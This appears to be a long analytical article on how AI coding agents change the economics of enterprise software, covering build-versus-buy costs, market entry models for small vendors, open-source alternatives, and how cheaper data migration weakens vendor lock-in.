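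Greenleaf Management, a property manager in Atlanta with about 55 employees, says it saves around $100,000 a year. Its new application costs about $300 a month to maintain, the same as the invented niche tool. 李 adds that Greenleaf used to employ one full-time person and an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account. For a firm of that size, administration can cost as much as the subscription, and an application that does only what the firm needs removes much of that cost. Greenleaf also dropped two specialised property-management products, Entrata and Yardi.

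The other cases look similar. Atonom, a 45-person start-up in Utah, replaced a $40,000-a-year Salesforce contract with an application that it expects to run for $1,200 a year. Hank AI, a medical software company with 24 full-time staff, also gave up a $40,000-a-year contract and expects to pay about $500.

These running costs leave out most of the items that make up the cost of building. Atonom's figures imply a saving of $116,400 over three years before counting staff time. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 32 hours of work a month, so Atonom would probably still save money after any reasonable amount of upkeep. The saving is less clear for the Seattle Seawolves, a professional rugby team with 70 staff. Four of its engineers spent four months replacing Salesforce and a ticketing system with their own software, and the team says this saves about $100,000 a year. If the engineers did nothing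 else in those months, their time at the same rate was worth about $256,000, or two and a half years of savings.

Bobby Mukherjee, who runs the consulting firm Loka, told The Information that replacing subscription software takes engineers away from work that sets a business apart, PYMNTS reports. If those engineers could have earned the firm more than $100 an hour on other work, the cost of building is higher still. Salesforce's president, Srini Tallapragada, told investors that "you can't vibe code your way to enterprise reliability and security", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The five firms are successes that a reporter found within months of the change, so they show that small firms sometimes build but not how often the attempt fails.

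The firms left Salesforce, which the popular argument treats as the typical safe platform, but they made little use of it as a platform. Greenleaf partner Dave Codrea said the firm was "only using a little piece of it", according to EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses*. Greenleaf was paying a platform's price but had to rebuild only that piece. It was closer to the 40-seat customer in the worked examples than to the 1,000-seat one, but with a much larger bill.

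### How the build option lowers prices

A customer that could build its own software may get most of the benefit without building it if the vendor lowers its price. In the niche example, building costs $31,400. Renewing for 36 months would cost the same if the vendor charged $18.33 per seat per month, which comes to $26,400 for 40 seats, plus $5,000 for integration and administration. Before agents, the break-even price was $57.22, so the possibility of building put no pressure on a vendor that charged $25 to lower its price.

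Suppose the customer brings its estimate to the renewal meeting. If each seat costs the vendor about a dollar a month to serve, the vendor would much rather accept $18 a seat than lose the account. It gives up about $10,000 over three years, and the customer doesn't build a replacement. The account doesn't count as churn, but the vendor's revenue from it has fallen by 28 percent.

A vendor with a public price list has a harder choice, because it may have to extend a discount for one group to every customer. Suppose it sells 4,000 seats to teams of 40, which could build their own tool, and another 4,000 to teams of five, which couldn't. Cutting the list price from $25 to $18 a seat costs $56,000 a month. Keeping it at $25 and losing all the larger teams costs $96,000, after subtracting what the vendor saves by not serving them. A discount reserved for larger teams costs only $28,000. If the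 vendor can't offer one, it should lower the list price, and the five-person teams will also benefit from the larger teams' ability to build. If small teams held 16,000 seats instead, cutting the list price would cost $140,000, and the vendor should accept losing the larger teams.

A customer's threat to build its own software has to be credible to win a discount. Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 two CNBC reporters with no coding experience made a working copy of a dashboard from Monday.com, a project-management product, in under an hour. Their copy shows that such software can be quick to build, but a vendor that understands its customers' costs would ask who will test the copy, move the records and fix it next year. Vendors can't always tell which customers could do that work, so some buyers who would never build will get a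 discount too.

Customers' option to build also limits how much large platforms can raise prices. In the worked example, building becomes cheaper than subscribing once the platform charges more than about $182 a seat. If writing the platform had cost $20 million before coding agents, that limit would have been about $738. The vendor can still charge $150, but it has lost most of its room to raise the price.

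Klotz thinks vendors are more likely to spend their savings from AI on new features and closer integration than to pass them on to customers. A feature that a customer values at $7 a seat would keep the account as well as a $7 discount on each seat, so customers' ability to build their own software might lead to better products at the same price. That would do little for a customer like Greenleaf, which already had more features than it wanted.

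The people who negotiate these contracts mostly expect better terms for buyers. A software founder interviewed by Tech Brew predicted that AI's biggest effect would be lower prices, as technology chiefs negotiate better deals. *AIの「破壊的」影響を受けるSaaSベンダーとの交渉* (2026), an April note in Japanese from the research firm Gartner, advises buyers to negotiate hard on price and unfavourable terms in return for long contracts or spending on the vendor's AI features. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, describes recurring revenue as feeling less recurring because its writer now considers other options at every renewal.

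Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* is less encouraging for buyers. It argues that large vendors are changing buyers' bargaining power during deployment, before renewal talks begin. One change is a move towards charging by consumption, which makes it harder for a customer to predict what it will pay next year and compare that with the cost of building. All of this is forecast and advice. Discounts are private, so nobody outside the vendors can yet say how much the option to build has lowered prices.

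### Klotz's seven factors

Klotz considers cost and six other factors. He takes them from the theory of Coase and Williamson and from the resource-based view of strategy, which holds that a firm gains a lasting advantage from resources that are valuable, rare and hard to copy. For each factor, he asks what agents change for a firm that builds and for vendors, who can use agents too.

| Factor | What agents change | Where the balance moves |
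|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | Writing gets much cheaper and upkeep somewhat cheaper, but models and checking add costs | Strongly to building for simple applications, hardly at all for systems of record |
| Competitive advantage | Firms can afford more custom software | To building, where a firm's own data or methods matter |
| Fit to the firm's own processes | Agents can write very specific software if staff can say what they need | To building |
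| Dependence on a vendor | The firm owns its code but relies on an AI provider | Moderately to building |
| Speed | Building a well-defined tool can be nearly as fast as subscribing | To building in new categories, little in mature ones |
| Quality and compliance | Generated code can contain subtle errors, and the firm is liable for them | Strongly to buying in regulated industries |
| In-house capability | Building needs people who can direct and check agents | To buying for firms without them |

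The second factor leads to what Klotz calls a rarity paradox. If agents let every firm write custom software cheaply, that software stops being rare and no longer sets any firm apart. Klotz concludes that the lasting advantage would be skill at directing agents, which takes time to learn.

Klotz argues that a company that builds its own software no longer does everything in-house. If it builds with AI agents, it owns the program but rents the AI that writes it, paying by use, and may reveal its source code and business rules to the AI provider. Klotz considers this dependence weaker than dependence on a software vendor, because several providers offer similar models and the company can move its code between them.

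He considers building unviable below some minimum of in-house skill, the seventh factor, however favourable the other six are. The formula from Malo and colleagues has no such minimum, but higher costs can lead to much the same result. Suppose the 40-seat customer has nobody who can supervise an agent and hires a contractor at twice the price for implementation, verification and maintenance. Building then costs $50,200, so the customer renews its subscription.

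### Klotz's four types of application

From complexity, specificity to the firm and exposure to regulation, Klotz derives four types of application:

- **Commodity utilities** are simple, generic and lightly regulated, such as internal tools, basic dashboards and small automations. Firms should build these by default.
- **Differentiating custom applications** are specific to the firm, such as customer-facing features or the automation of its own processes. Firms should consider building first.
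- **Regulated standard applications** are generic but carry legal duties, such as healthcare records and financial reporting. Firms should buy from a certified vendor.
- **Mission-critical systems of record** include core banking and the systems that run a company's finances and supply chain. Firms should keep buying them and build only at the edges.

This framework is a reasonable starting point for a technology chief with 300 applications to review, but it hasn't been tested. Klotz says that nobody has validated it across industries or firm sizes, that different weights could change the recommendation for borderline applications, and that a proper test would have to follow firms for years. The underlying theory, transaction cost economics, has much better support. Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of it by 2006, which broadly confirmed it. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles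 on outsourcing information technology, in which specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most reliable predictors of what firms chose. Those studies predate coding agents, so they can't confirm his judgement of how far agents shift each factor.

The four types also don't cover every product. Three properties, each high or low, allow eight combinations. Klotz keeps the four he considers most common, but he doesn't count how many products fall into each. The veterinary drug register described earlier is simple but regulated, and a professional video editor is complex, generic and barely regulated. Neither clearly fits one of the four types, and many specialised products resemble one or the other.

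A more serious difficulty is that a firm classifies its own applications. Greenleaf's customer system could count as a system of record, which under the framework a firm should buy, or as a simple utility, which it should build. Anyone who knows Greenleaf built its own will be tempted to call it a utility. Williamson recalls that transaction costs once had a bad name among economists for this reason, since people could always find some cost to explain whatever had happened. To test Klotz's types, researchers would have to classify a company's applications before finding out which ones it replaced.

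The recommendation for commodity utilities seems inconsistent with Williamson's theory. Klotz says that low specificity removes one of the strongest arguments for buying, but Williamson treats it as a reason to buy, because many sellers can supply a generic product and compete on price. Agents cut those sellers' costs too. The 40-seat customer can save $9,600 by building. If a competent rival offers the same tool at $10 a seat, switching costs $25,400, including the same $5,000 for integration and administration and $6,000 for migration and retraining. Switching therefore saves $15,600, and the rival handles maintenance.

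## New rivals for small software vendors

A rival that offers its tool to a 40-seat customer at $10 a seat has to earn back its own costs. That requirement used to protect many small vendors, because their markets were too small to cover the cost of developing the same program twice.

### Markets with room for one vendor

Bresnahan and Reiss (1987) define an entry threshold as the market size at which a firm's income, after the cost of serving customers, covers its fixed costs. A hypothetical vendor that spends $600,000 a year on development and earns $96 a year from each subscriber, after the cost of serving them, has a threshold of 6,250 subscribers. The market must be more than twice that size to support two such vendors, because price competition reduces what each subscriber brings in.

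In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss measured how much profit per consumer falls as rivals enter by comparing isolated local markets with one, two or more firms in five retail and professional trades. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), it fell by 40 to 50 percent when a second firm arrived, in every trade except plumbing. Firms that entered after the fourth had little further effect on competition.

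Suppose the drop is 50 percent for the vendor's product, so that each subscriber contributes $48 once there are two sellers. Two vendors then need 25,000 subscribers between them to cover their costs. In a market of 20,000, a single vendor makes a large profit, but a newcomer that won half the subscribers would lose money, collecting $480,000 and spending $600,000. Any competent team could write the program, but a sensible one would stay out because its own entry would lower the price too far.

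If development costs fall to $60,000 a year, two vendors can live on 2,500 subscribers, and the market of 20,000 has room for several.

### How many sellers fit

Steven Salop's circle model is a way to estimate how many firms will enter a market. Ellison (2022), in a lecture on entry, illustrates it with ice-cream stands around the beaches of an island. For software, each point on the circle represents a taste, such as wanting a screen recorder with a single button or one with control over every zoom. Each customer weighs a product's price against how far it is from what they want.

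Let m be the number of customers, N the number of sellers, K the fixed cost of entering and c the cost of serving one customer. The quantity t measures how much customers dislike a poor fit, in dollars per full trip around the circle. The model has three steps.

1. Evenly spaced sellers compete with their neighbours, which sets the price at c + t/N. The markup is t/N.
2. Each seller serves m/N customers and earns mt/N² before fixed costs.
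3. New sellers arrive until those earnings equal K, so N = √(mt/K).

The square root appears because a new seller reduces the others' earnings both by taking customers and by lowering the price. Doubling the number of sellers leaves each with a quarter of its previous earnings. If K falls to a tenth of its old value, the number of sellers, N, rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, and the markup falls to about 32 percent of its old level.

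In a niche of 25,000 customers with t at $96 and c at $12, two vendors fit at a development cost of $600,000, and each charges $60. If the development cost falls to $60,000, the formula gives 6.3 sellers, so six fit and the price drops to $28. Revenue for each of the original two vendors falls from $750,000 to about $117,000, although the niche has as many customers as before.

Smaller cost cuts may attract no new vendors. Ellison stresses that the number of sellers must be a whole number, so it changes only when the entry cost crosses a threshold. In this niche, a third vendor can't cover its costs until the entry cost, K, falls below about $267,000. If development gets 50 percent cheaper, nobody enters, and each of the two existing vendors gains $300,000 a year. Some small vendors may still be benefiting in this way, because agents have cut the cost of writing code far more than the cost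 of a finished, maintained product.

The circle model also assumes that customers want different things. Ellison contrasts it with a model by Shaked and Sutton in which everyone agrees on which product is best and extra quality adds little to the cost of each sale. In that model, only a few sellers survive even if entry costs almost nothing, because everybody buys the best product once prices fall near cost. A transcription tool that customers judge purely on accuracy looks more like this case. Low entry costs would not attract many sellers to such a niche, but they could still attract one with a better product that takes most of the customers.

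### How much of the entry cost is code

Salop's formula gives the same proportional changes for niches and platforms. In a market of five million seats, cutting the fixed cost K to a tenth also multiplies the number of sellers by 3.16 and reduces the markup to 32 percent of its previous level. If cheaper code threatens small vendors more than large ones, the reason must be that code makes up a larger share of the cost of competing with small vendors.

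The next table assumes that code gets 90 percent cheaper and every other cost of entry stays the same.

| Share of entry cost that is code | Entry cost afterwards | Number of sellers | Markup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of before | 3.16 times as many | 32% of before |
| 90% | 19% | 2.29 times | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.35 times | 74% |
| 20% | 82% | 1.10 times | 91% |

In the bottom row, even free code would leave the markup at 89 percent. A screen recorder probably belongs near the top and a new rival to Salesforce much lower, since the rival would also have to pay for sales staff, security audits and connections to other programs, and spend years building trust. These placements are guesses, and the claim about small and large products depends heavily on them.

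Sellers also choose how much to spend on some of these items. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, separates costs set by technology, such as the smallest workable factory, from the advertising and research budgets that firms choose in order to make customers prefer their product. A bigger budget brings in more in a larger market, so rivals spend more and the market never fills up with small firms. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust*, tested these predictions and found support for most of them. Markets where technology set the costs could be less concentrated, and their minimum concentration fell faster as they grew.

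Cheap code could start such an advertising race in a niche. Suppose each of the six vendors charging $28 must spend $240,000 a year on advertising to be noticed. Each vendor's yearly cost of competing would rise to $300,000, the niche would support only two vendors, and the price would return to $60. Customers would get none of the savings from coding agents, which would go to the sellers of advertising and the two remaining vendors.

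Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, asked why firms that invent something so often earn little from it. Where imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to bring the invention to customers, such as distribution and service. Legal protection often does little to prevent this, and *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, which uses the same framework, observes that patents work less well in practice than in theory. The first vendor to offer automatic zoom can't keep the idea to itself for long. It may still do well if tutorial makers recommend its product and its support staff answer within the hour. If it has neither, a copy from a company with millions of existing users could take most of the profit.

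### More apps without more use

App stores provide the best evidence so far on whether cheaper code brings in new sellers. Demirer and colleagues first measured how agents affect individual developers. They then counted new products each month in four marketplaces, excluding products from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung.

- **Apple's App Store** received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026.
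- **Google Play** had been shrinking, from more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025. It then recovered to about 60,000.
- **The Chrome Web Store**, which sells browser extensions, went from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. The rise began in 2024, before the main coding agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped.
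- **SourceForge**, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and installations on Google's and Chrome's. They had no such figure for SourceForge. Total use was roughly flat on the two phone stores between 2024 and 2025, and on Chrome it continued an earlier fall. Twice as many new apps together won no more users than the smaller groups before them, so established apps were probably losing no more customers to newcomers than they used to.

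A growing share of the new products attracted almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten installations rose from 18 to 31 percent.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from these shares that the extra apps did not give people products better suited to their tastes. That inference is less certain than the finding about total use. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. A vendor could then face a third more new rivals with real users, even though the typical new app did worse.

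The researchers offer two explanations for the flat use and can't distinguish between them. The extra products may be poor, since someone still has to test and polish them and adapt them to what people want, and easier coding may attract developers who skip this work. Or the products may be as good as before but compete for a fixed amount of attention in search rankings, recommendations and word of mouth. Better agents could fix poor quality within a year or two, exposing established vendors to more competition, whereas limited attention would continue to protect vendors that already have it.

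The data cover barely a year of agent-written apps, and new products take time to catch on. Most of the data also come from consumer stores, where a buyer risks a few dollars. A company choosing a tool for 40 people searches more carefully and might find good new products sooner.

### Getting noticed

Customers tend to avoid newcomers that have no reviews, which makes it hard for newcomers to get any. Ellison illustrates this with restaurants, using a model by the economist Nikhil Vellodi. In the model, newcomers charge less than their costs to attract the first customers, and some give up after one or two bad reviews.

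Software sellers can overcome this more cheaply than restaurants, which have a limited number of tables. The hypothetical vendor could serve 1,000 free users for $12,000 a year and collect their reviews. However, free trials only reach people who have heard of the product, and advertising becomes hard to afford once entry has pushed prices down. If it costs $50 in advertising to win a subscriber and 30 percent of subscribers leave each year, the old markup of $48 a year brings in $160 from the average subscriber. The new markup of $16 brings in $53, which barely covers the advertising. A vendor that people already recommend to each other doesn't have this expense. Cheaper coding may therefore leave a niche with one familiar product and many cheaper ones that few customers see.

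### Free alternatives to twelve products

Some of the new rivals are free. Malo and colleagues chose their commercial products before searching for open-source alternatives, which kept them from picking only products with famous imitators. They chose two products each for screen recording, writing, PDF files, design, productivity and software development.

The search covered GitHub and other sites and used two definitions of an open-source alternative. Under the narrow definition, a project's description had to name the commercial product and at least 50 users had to have bookmarked it; 45 projects qualified. The broad definition required at least 20 bookmarks and a match with the product's main job, and 575 of 1,211 candidates qualified. The matching relied partly on keyword rules, so 575 is an upper limit. The narrow count is too low because a good free alternative to a screen recorder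 such as Screen Studio may not name that product in its description.

Only a third of the 575 alternatives (191) date from after February 2025, and most had existed for years before agents arrived. The new ones are unevenly spread across products. They include all of the alternatives to Screen Studio and four of the five to Smallpdf, a simple PDF tool, which is consistent with the argument about narrow products. The share of new GitHub projects whose creators call them an "open source alternative" also rose from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 in the past year, so these projects are increasing faster than new GitHub projects overall.

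Few of the new rivals have attracted many users. Malo and colleagues checked installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. The one strong challenger was Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, which developers use to send test requests to other programs. Bruno had 75,820 installations a year, 54 percent of Postman's figure. Postman's own installations had more than doubled since 2019, so Bruno may have been attracting new users rather than taking Postman's. Bruno also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor example of what agents can do. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking product Notion, reached 2.4 percent of Notion's installations.

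The Craft suite's 12 applications took 12 days to build and are about half ready by their makers' own estimate. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or requested changes, and people and automatic updaters downloaded the suite's files over four million times. Reviewers complained about missing features and heavy memory use. For this project, at least, finishing the product was harder than finding an audience. But the suite got an unusual amount of publicity, and an unknown developer with a decent PDF tool shouldn't expect the same reception.

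### Who maintains the free rivals

A free product is a serious rival only if somebody maintains it. In a small sample from the narrow search, the newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Part of this gap exists because older projects have had more time to recruit, but a project with four contributors can easily lose the one it depends on.

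Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, argue that AI coding could leave open-source software less well maintained. They model developers who write packages, reusable code that others build into their own programs. A developer does the work of writing a package before knowing how good it will be, then shares it if the expected reward justifies the work of documenting and maintaining it. The reward comes from direct contact with users, who may read the documentation, hire the developer or buy a paid add-on. When an AI agent selects and installs the package, the user may never learn its name, and the developer may lose that reward.

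While only developers use AI, packages cost less to write, more people write them, and the average quality of the shared ones rises. In the long run, ordinary users switch to agents too, and the outcome is worse. If 70 percent of use goes through agents, the reward per user falls by 70 percent, but the cost of writing a package falls by only about 12 percent. The number of shared packages then falls by 70 percent. With the researchers' preferred parameter values, their formulas also imply that average quality falls by about 5 percent and users' total benefit by about 36 percent, even though AI has made each remaining package easier to use.

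Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, shows the sort of split between usage and revenue found in the model. Its creator reported that more people were using it than ever, but visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent.

The bleak result depends on maintainers earning only from direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that the number of developers writing packages would hold steady if each person using a package through AI earned maintainers at least 84 percent as much as a direct user. They suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians. The model also assumes a fixed cost of maintenance, which agents might lower.

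The model leaves out subscription software, so its implications for small vendors have to be inferred. A vendor would gain if its free rivals fell into disrepair, but commercial products contain many of the same open-source packages, and the vendor would have to fix or replace the neglected ones. Low-priced new entrants would probably lose more, because their agents assemble programs from those packages and they have few staff to repair them. The recent growth in free alternatives fits the model's early stage but doesn't show whether the later stage will follow.

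### Assistants and bundles

In Salop's model, sellers must recover their costs within the niche. The owner of a general AI assistant spreads its costs over thousands of kinds of task, so it can enter a niche too small to support two vendors. Someone who already subscribes to an assistant can usually reword one more paragraph at no extra cost, so a specialised rewording tool has to offer an improvement worth its full price.

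The clearest record of people moving to assistants comes from Stack Overflow, a free help site for programmers. Malo and colleagues report that its users posted an average of 112,934 questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The site had already lost more than a third of its questions between 2017 and 2022, so AI explains only part of the fall. A study that Koren and colleagues cite compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and estimated the loss due to ChatGPT at about 25 percent within six months. People may be more attached to a tool they pay for than to a free site, and no one has yet published figures that tie cancelled subscriptions to the use of assistants.

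Large platforms can also add a niche product's main function to what they already sell, as they did long before coding agents. Microsoft included its chat program Teams in Office subscriptions from 2017, and Slack, which sold workplace chat separately, complained to the European Commission in 2020. Salesforce bought Slack the following year.

Coding agents make smaller niches worth entering for large platforms. Suppose a platform has 100,000 seats that each contribute $300 a year. If a built-in screen recorder costs $600,000 a year to develop, the platform has to win or keep 2,000 seats with it to break even. If agents cut that cost to $60,000, it needs only 200. The actual savings would be smaller, because a large vendor has to test a new feature against the rest of its product, but many functions that were once too minor to build would still become worth adding. The platform also doesn't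 have to work to get the feature noticed, since its customers see the new button the next time they log in.

A free platform feature can take customers from small vendors even if it isn't the best product. In the circle example, customers whose needs are close to what the platform offers would take the free feature. Only those more than 29 percent of the way round the circle from it in either direction, about 42 percent of the niche, would pay $28 for a tool that fitted them exactly. Nobody would pay the old price of $60.

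## Switching costs and what AI does to them

A cheaper product wins a customer only if the saving exceeds the cost of moving. In the earlier examples, migration and retraining cost the 40-seat customer $6,000 and the 1,000-seat platform customer $3 million. If agents cut the platform customer's switching cost, platforms become easier to leave, even for customers who would never build their own replacement.

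### What a customer pays to leave

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace switching costs to investments that suit only one seller and that the customer would have to repeat with another. To switch, a company that has used the same customer system for eight years would have to transfer its records, set up its approval rules, reports and permissions again, and retrain its staff. It would usually run and pay for both systems during the move, and it may owe the old vendor the rest of a contract. There is also a small chance that the move goes badly wrong, leaving invoices unsent or staff unpaid.

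Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer bears once, from transaction costs, which it bears at every move. A customer that returns to its old system doesn't have to retrain staff who already know it, but it does have to migrate its records again. Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish real costs, such as the working hours spent on retraining, from contractual ones, such as a forfeited loyalty discount or a termination fee. A termination fee only transfers money from the customer to the vendor, and coding agents don't reduce it.

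Contracts also affect bargaining power at renewal. If the 1,000-seat customer leaves with a year left on its contract, it owes $1.8 million for seats it no longer uses, so it will want to leave when the contract ends. But if the move takes 18 months and the vendor quotes its new price six months before the contract ends, the customer can't finish moving in time. If the move took five months, it could wait for the quote and then decide.

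Habit also discourages switching. In a study of breakfast cereal that Farrell and Klemperer cite, households behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Small costs like this add up for a rival that needs many customers, a point that the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 9* takes from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. If 25,000 subscribers each regard changing screen recorders as a $20 nuisance, a rival has to offer $500,000 in discounts to win them all.

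### How vendors charge for lock-in

Vendors compete hard for new customers because they know those customers will find it difficult to leave later. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical vendors, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and s is the switching cost. Solving the model starts with the second period and works back to the first.

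1. In the second period, the customer's vendor can charge just under c₂ + s. The rival would sell at c₂, but the customer would also have to pay s to move.
2. In the first period, both vendors want a customer who will later be worth s in profit. They bid until the price reaches c₁ − s.
3. Over both periods, the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if moving were free.

Suppose a seat costs a vendor $10 a month to provide, each period is a three-year contract, and switching costs $150 a seat. The customer pays $5.83 a month per seat under the first contract and $14.17 under the second. The total is $720 a seat, which is what six years of service costs the vendor.

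In practice, early discounts often don't offset the later profits from lock-in. With a switching cost of $3,000 a seat, a platform vendor would have to price its first contract $3,000 a seat below cost, which could mean paying customers to sign up. Farrell and Klemperer accept that later profits may not be passed on to customers as early discounts. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, adds that vendors tend to concentrate on their own locked-in customers and leave each other's alone, so most models predict higher profits. He acknowledges little convincing field evidence for this, although the few laboratory experiments support it.

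The pattern of low prices followed by high ones is clearest where the vendor negotiates with each customer, as sellers of enterprise software do. A vendor with a single public price has to compromise between charging its existing customers more and attracting new ones. The more existing customers it has, the higher it sets the price. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It leaves room for newcomers to sell to firms that have no vendor yet, but taking customers from other vendors is much harder. Cheaper migration would let newcomers pursue those customers without waiting for new firms to appear.

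*Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998), a set of notes to their book *Information Rules*, extends the reasoning to a customer who can leave in any month. Let p be the monthly price, c the monthly cost of service, r the monthly interest rate and d the discount vendors give new customers in their first month.

1. A customer gains by moving if the discount is larger than the switching cost, so competing vendors offer d = s.
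2. Competition drives the profit on each new customer to zero. The vendor earns p − c − s in the first month and p − c in every later month, which is worth (p − c)/r today, so (p − c) − s + (p − c)/r = 0.
3. Rearranging gives p = c + s × r/(1 + r).

The markup is in effect interest on the switching cost. At 1 percent a month, a switching cost of $150 a seat allows a monthly markup of $1.49 a seat, and a switching cost of $3,000 a seat allows $29.70.

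### What lock-in is worth to the two vendors

At renewal, a customer may simply compare the current vendor's price with a rival's over the next contract. In that case, the niche customer's $6,000 switching cost is $4.17 per seat per month over 36 months, and the platform customer's $3 million is $83.33. Each vendor can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before the customer gains by leaving.

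| | Niche tool, 40 seats | Platform, 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Price per seat per month | $25 | $150 |
| Switching cost | $6,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Premium it supports over 36 months | $4.17 | $83.33 |
| Premium if the switching cost halves | $2.08 | $41.67 |
| Loss as a share of the price | 8% | 28% |

These premiums are higher than the markups from Shapiro and Varian's formula because they are calculated for a rival that quotes its normal price and offers nothing extra. In the formula, rivals pay the customer's whole moving cost in order to earn the later markups. Real rivals probably do something in between. A rival could also halve the premium by guaranteeing its price for six years, which would have the same effect as halving the cost of migration.

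Halving the switching cost lowers the highest price the niche vendor can charge without losing the customer by about $2 a seat, and the platform's by about $42. The niche vendor had little lock-in to begin with. Against a rival charging $10, it can keep the customer only at $14.17 or less, and halving the switching cost lowers that limit to $12.08. The rival's price is a bigger problem for it than the lower switching cost.

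Lower switching costs can reduce a platform's pricing power even if it keeps every customer. Suppose that an equally good rival charges $90 a seat. At the original switching cost, the platform could charge up to $173 without losing the customer, so its $150 price was safe. When the switching cost halves, the limit drops to $131.67. The customer brings the rival's quote to the renewal meeting, and the vendor cuts its price by $18.33 a seat. The customer stays, but the vendor collects $660,000 less over three years, and its net revenue retention on the account is 88 percent.

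How much power the incumbent loses depends on its rivals. If the cheapest good alternative costs $120, the limit after halving is still above $150, and the incumbent doesn't have to lower its price. Cheaper migration also helps the large platforms take customers from one another, so each might end up with about as many customers as before, at lower prices. It also lowers the price above which customers would do better to build their own systems. For the 1,000-seat customer in the earlier comparison, that price falls from about $182 a seat to about $141, which is less than it pays now.

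When switching costs fall, the vendors that lose most are those that have already given discounts to lock customers in. A vendor that discounted a contract in 2023, expecting to charge a premium from 2026, can't take the discount back. New customers should expect smaller discounts, because their later loyalty is worth less to vendors.

### A migration step by step

To see how far the $3 million could fall, follow the 1,000-seat customer as it moves from one customer system to another.

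A company switching CRM software first exports its records. Contacts and deals usually come out as tables, while attachments, comments and the history of who changed what may need separate treatment. An agent can write the export scripts and check that the number of records matches.

Every field in the old system then needs a place in the new one. The old system may have eleven values for a customer's status and the new one four. An agent can compare the two structures and propose a match for each field within hours. The sales director still has to decide whether a "dormant" customer counts as lost, particularly if the decision affects bonuses.

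An agent cleaning the data readily spots that Smith Ltd and Smith Limited share an address and are probably the same company. But if the two records show different credit limits, someone in finance has to decide which is right.

The customer also has to rebuild its rules in the new system. For example, discounts above 15 percent might need a regional manager's approval, except for one client who agreed different terms by phone. An agent can read the rule in the old configuration, but the exception may exist only in an employee's memory. Klotz lists migrating old systems among the tasks that agents still do badly, because undocumented connections and unwritten business rules are hard to specify.

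During testing, staff run the same transactions through both systems and compare the results. Agents can write and run thousands of such tests and trace most differences to their causes. The person who signs the accounts still decides which differences are acceptable.

Agents can draft training guides for each role and answer questions as people work, but a thousand employees still have to spend time learning.

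At cutover, the company freezes the old system, copies the last changes and switches to the new one, often over a weekend. Most companies keep the old system running for a while in case something is missing. An agent can carry out the technical steps in order, but a manager has to decide whether the company is ready.

### How far the cost might fall

The consulting firm McKinsey gives estimates for several of these steps in *The end of ERP as we know it?* Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems run a company's finances, purchasing and often its payroll. McKinsey says that most large companies spend between $100 million and $1 billion on migrating one. It expects agents to shorten design and configuration from six to nine months down to two or three, and to cut the effort of testing by about 80 percent and the work of preparing training by 90 percent.

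The table below applies those figures to a hypothetical breakdown of the customer's $3 million. It assumes that design costs fall in proportion to design time and that agents halve the cost of exporting, mapping and cleaning data, for which McKinsey gives no figure.

| Step | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Export | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Mapping and cleaning | $600,000 | $300,000 |
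| Rebuilding rules | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Preparing training | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff time in training | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cutover and parallel running | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,000,000** | **$1,710,000** |

The switching cost falls by 43 percent, and the premium it supports falls from $83 to $47.50 a seat. Staff time and parallel running make up well over half of the remaining cost. Staff time is one working day for each of 1,000 people at $50 an hour, and parallel running is mostly three more months of the old subscription. Even if agents did everything else for free, these two items would still support a premium of about $28 a seat.

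McKinsey's figures are projections based on a set of first proofs of concept, and McKinsey advises companies on such programmes. It reports that most companies avoid significant experiments on large ERP programmes and that the firms they hire for the work are largely keeping to their established methods. It expects change management, getting employees to accept a new way of working, to become the main constraint. If agents delivered only half of the savings in the table, the switching cost would be about $2.36 million and the premium about $65.

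A new vendor can also pay for part of a customer's move, and agents may make that cheaper. Once the vendor has moved one customer off a platform, it knows how the platform's standard fields match its own and can reuse that mapping for later customers.

### What companies have measured

Salesforce reports that a team using AI agents took 13 days to move 33 endpoints, the addresses through which programs send requests to one another, to a new cloud design. The company estimated that the work would have taken 231 person-days by hand, or seven per endpoint, and describes the result as 18 times faster. That ratio divides person-days by calendar days, so it is right only if one person did the work. If five people worked for all 13 days, they used 65 person-days, and the gain was about three and a half times. Nobody did the same job by hand to check the 231-day estimate.

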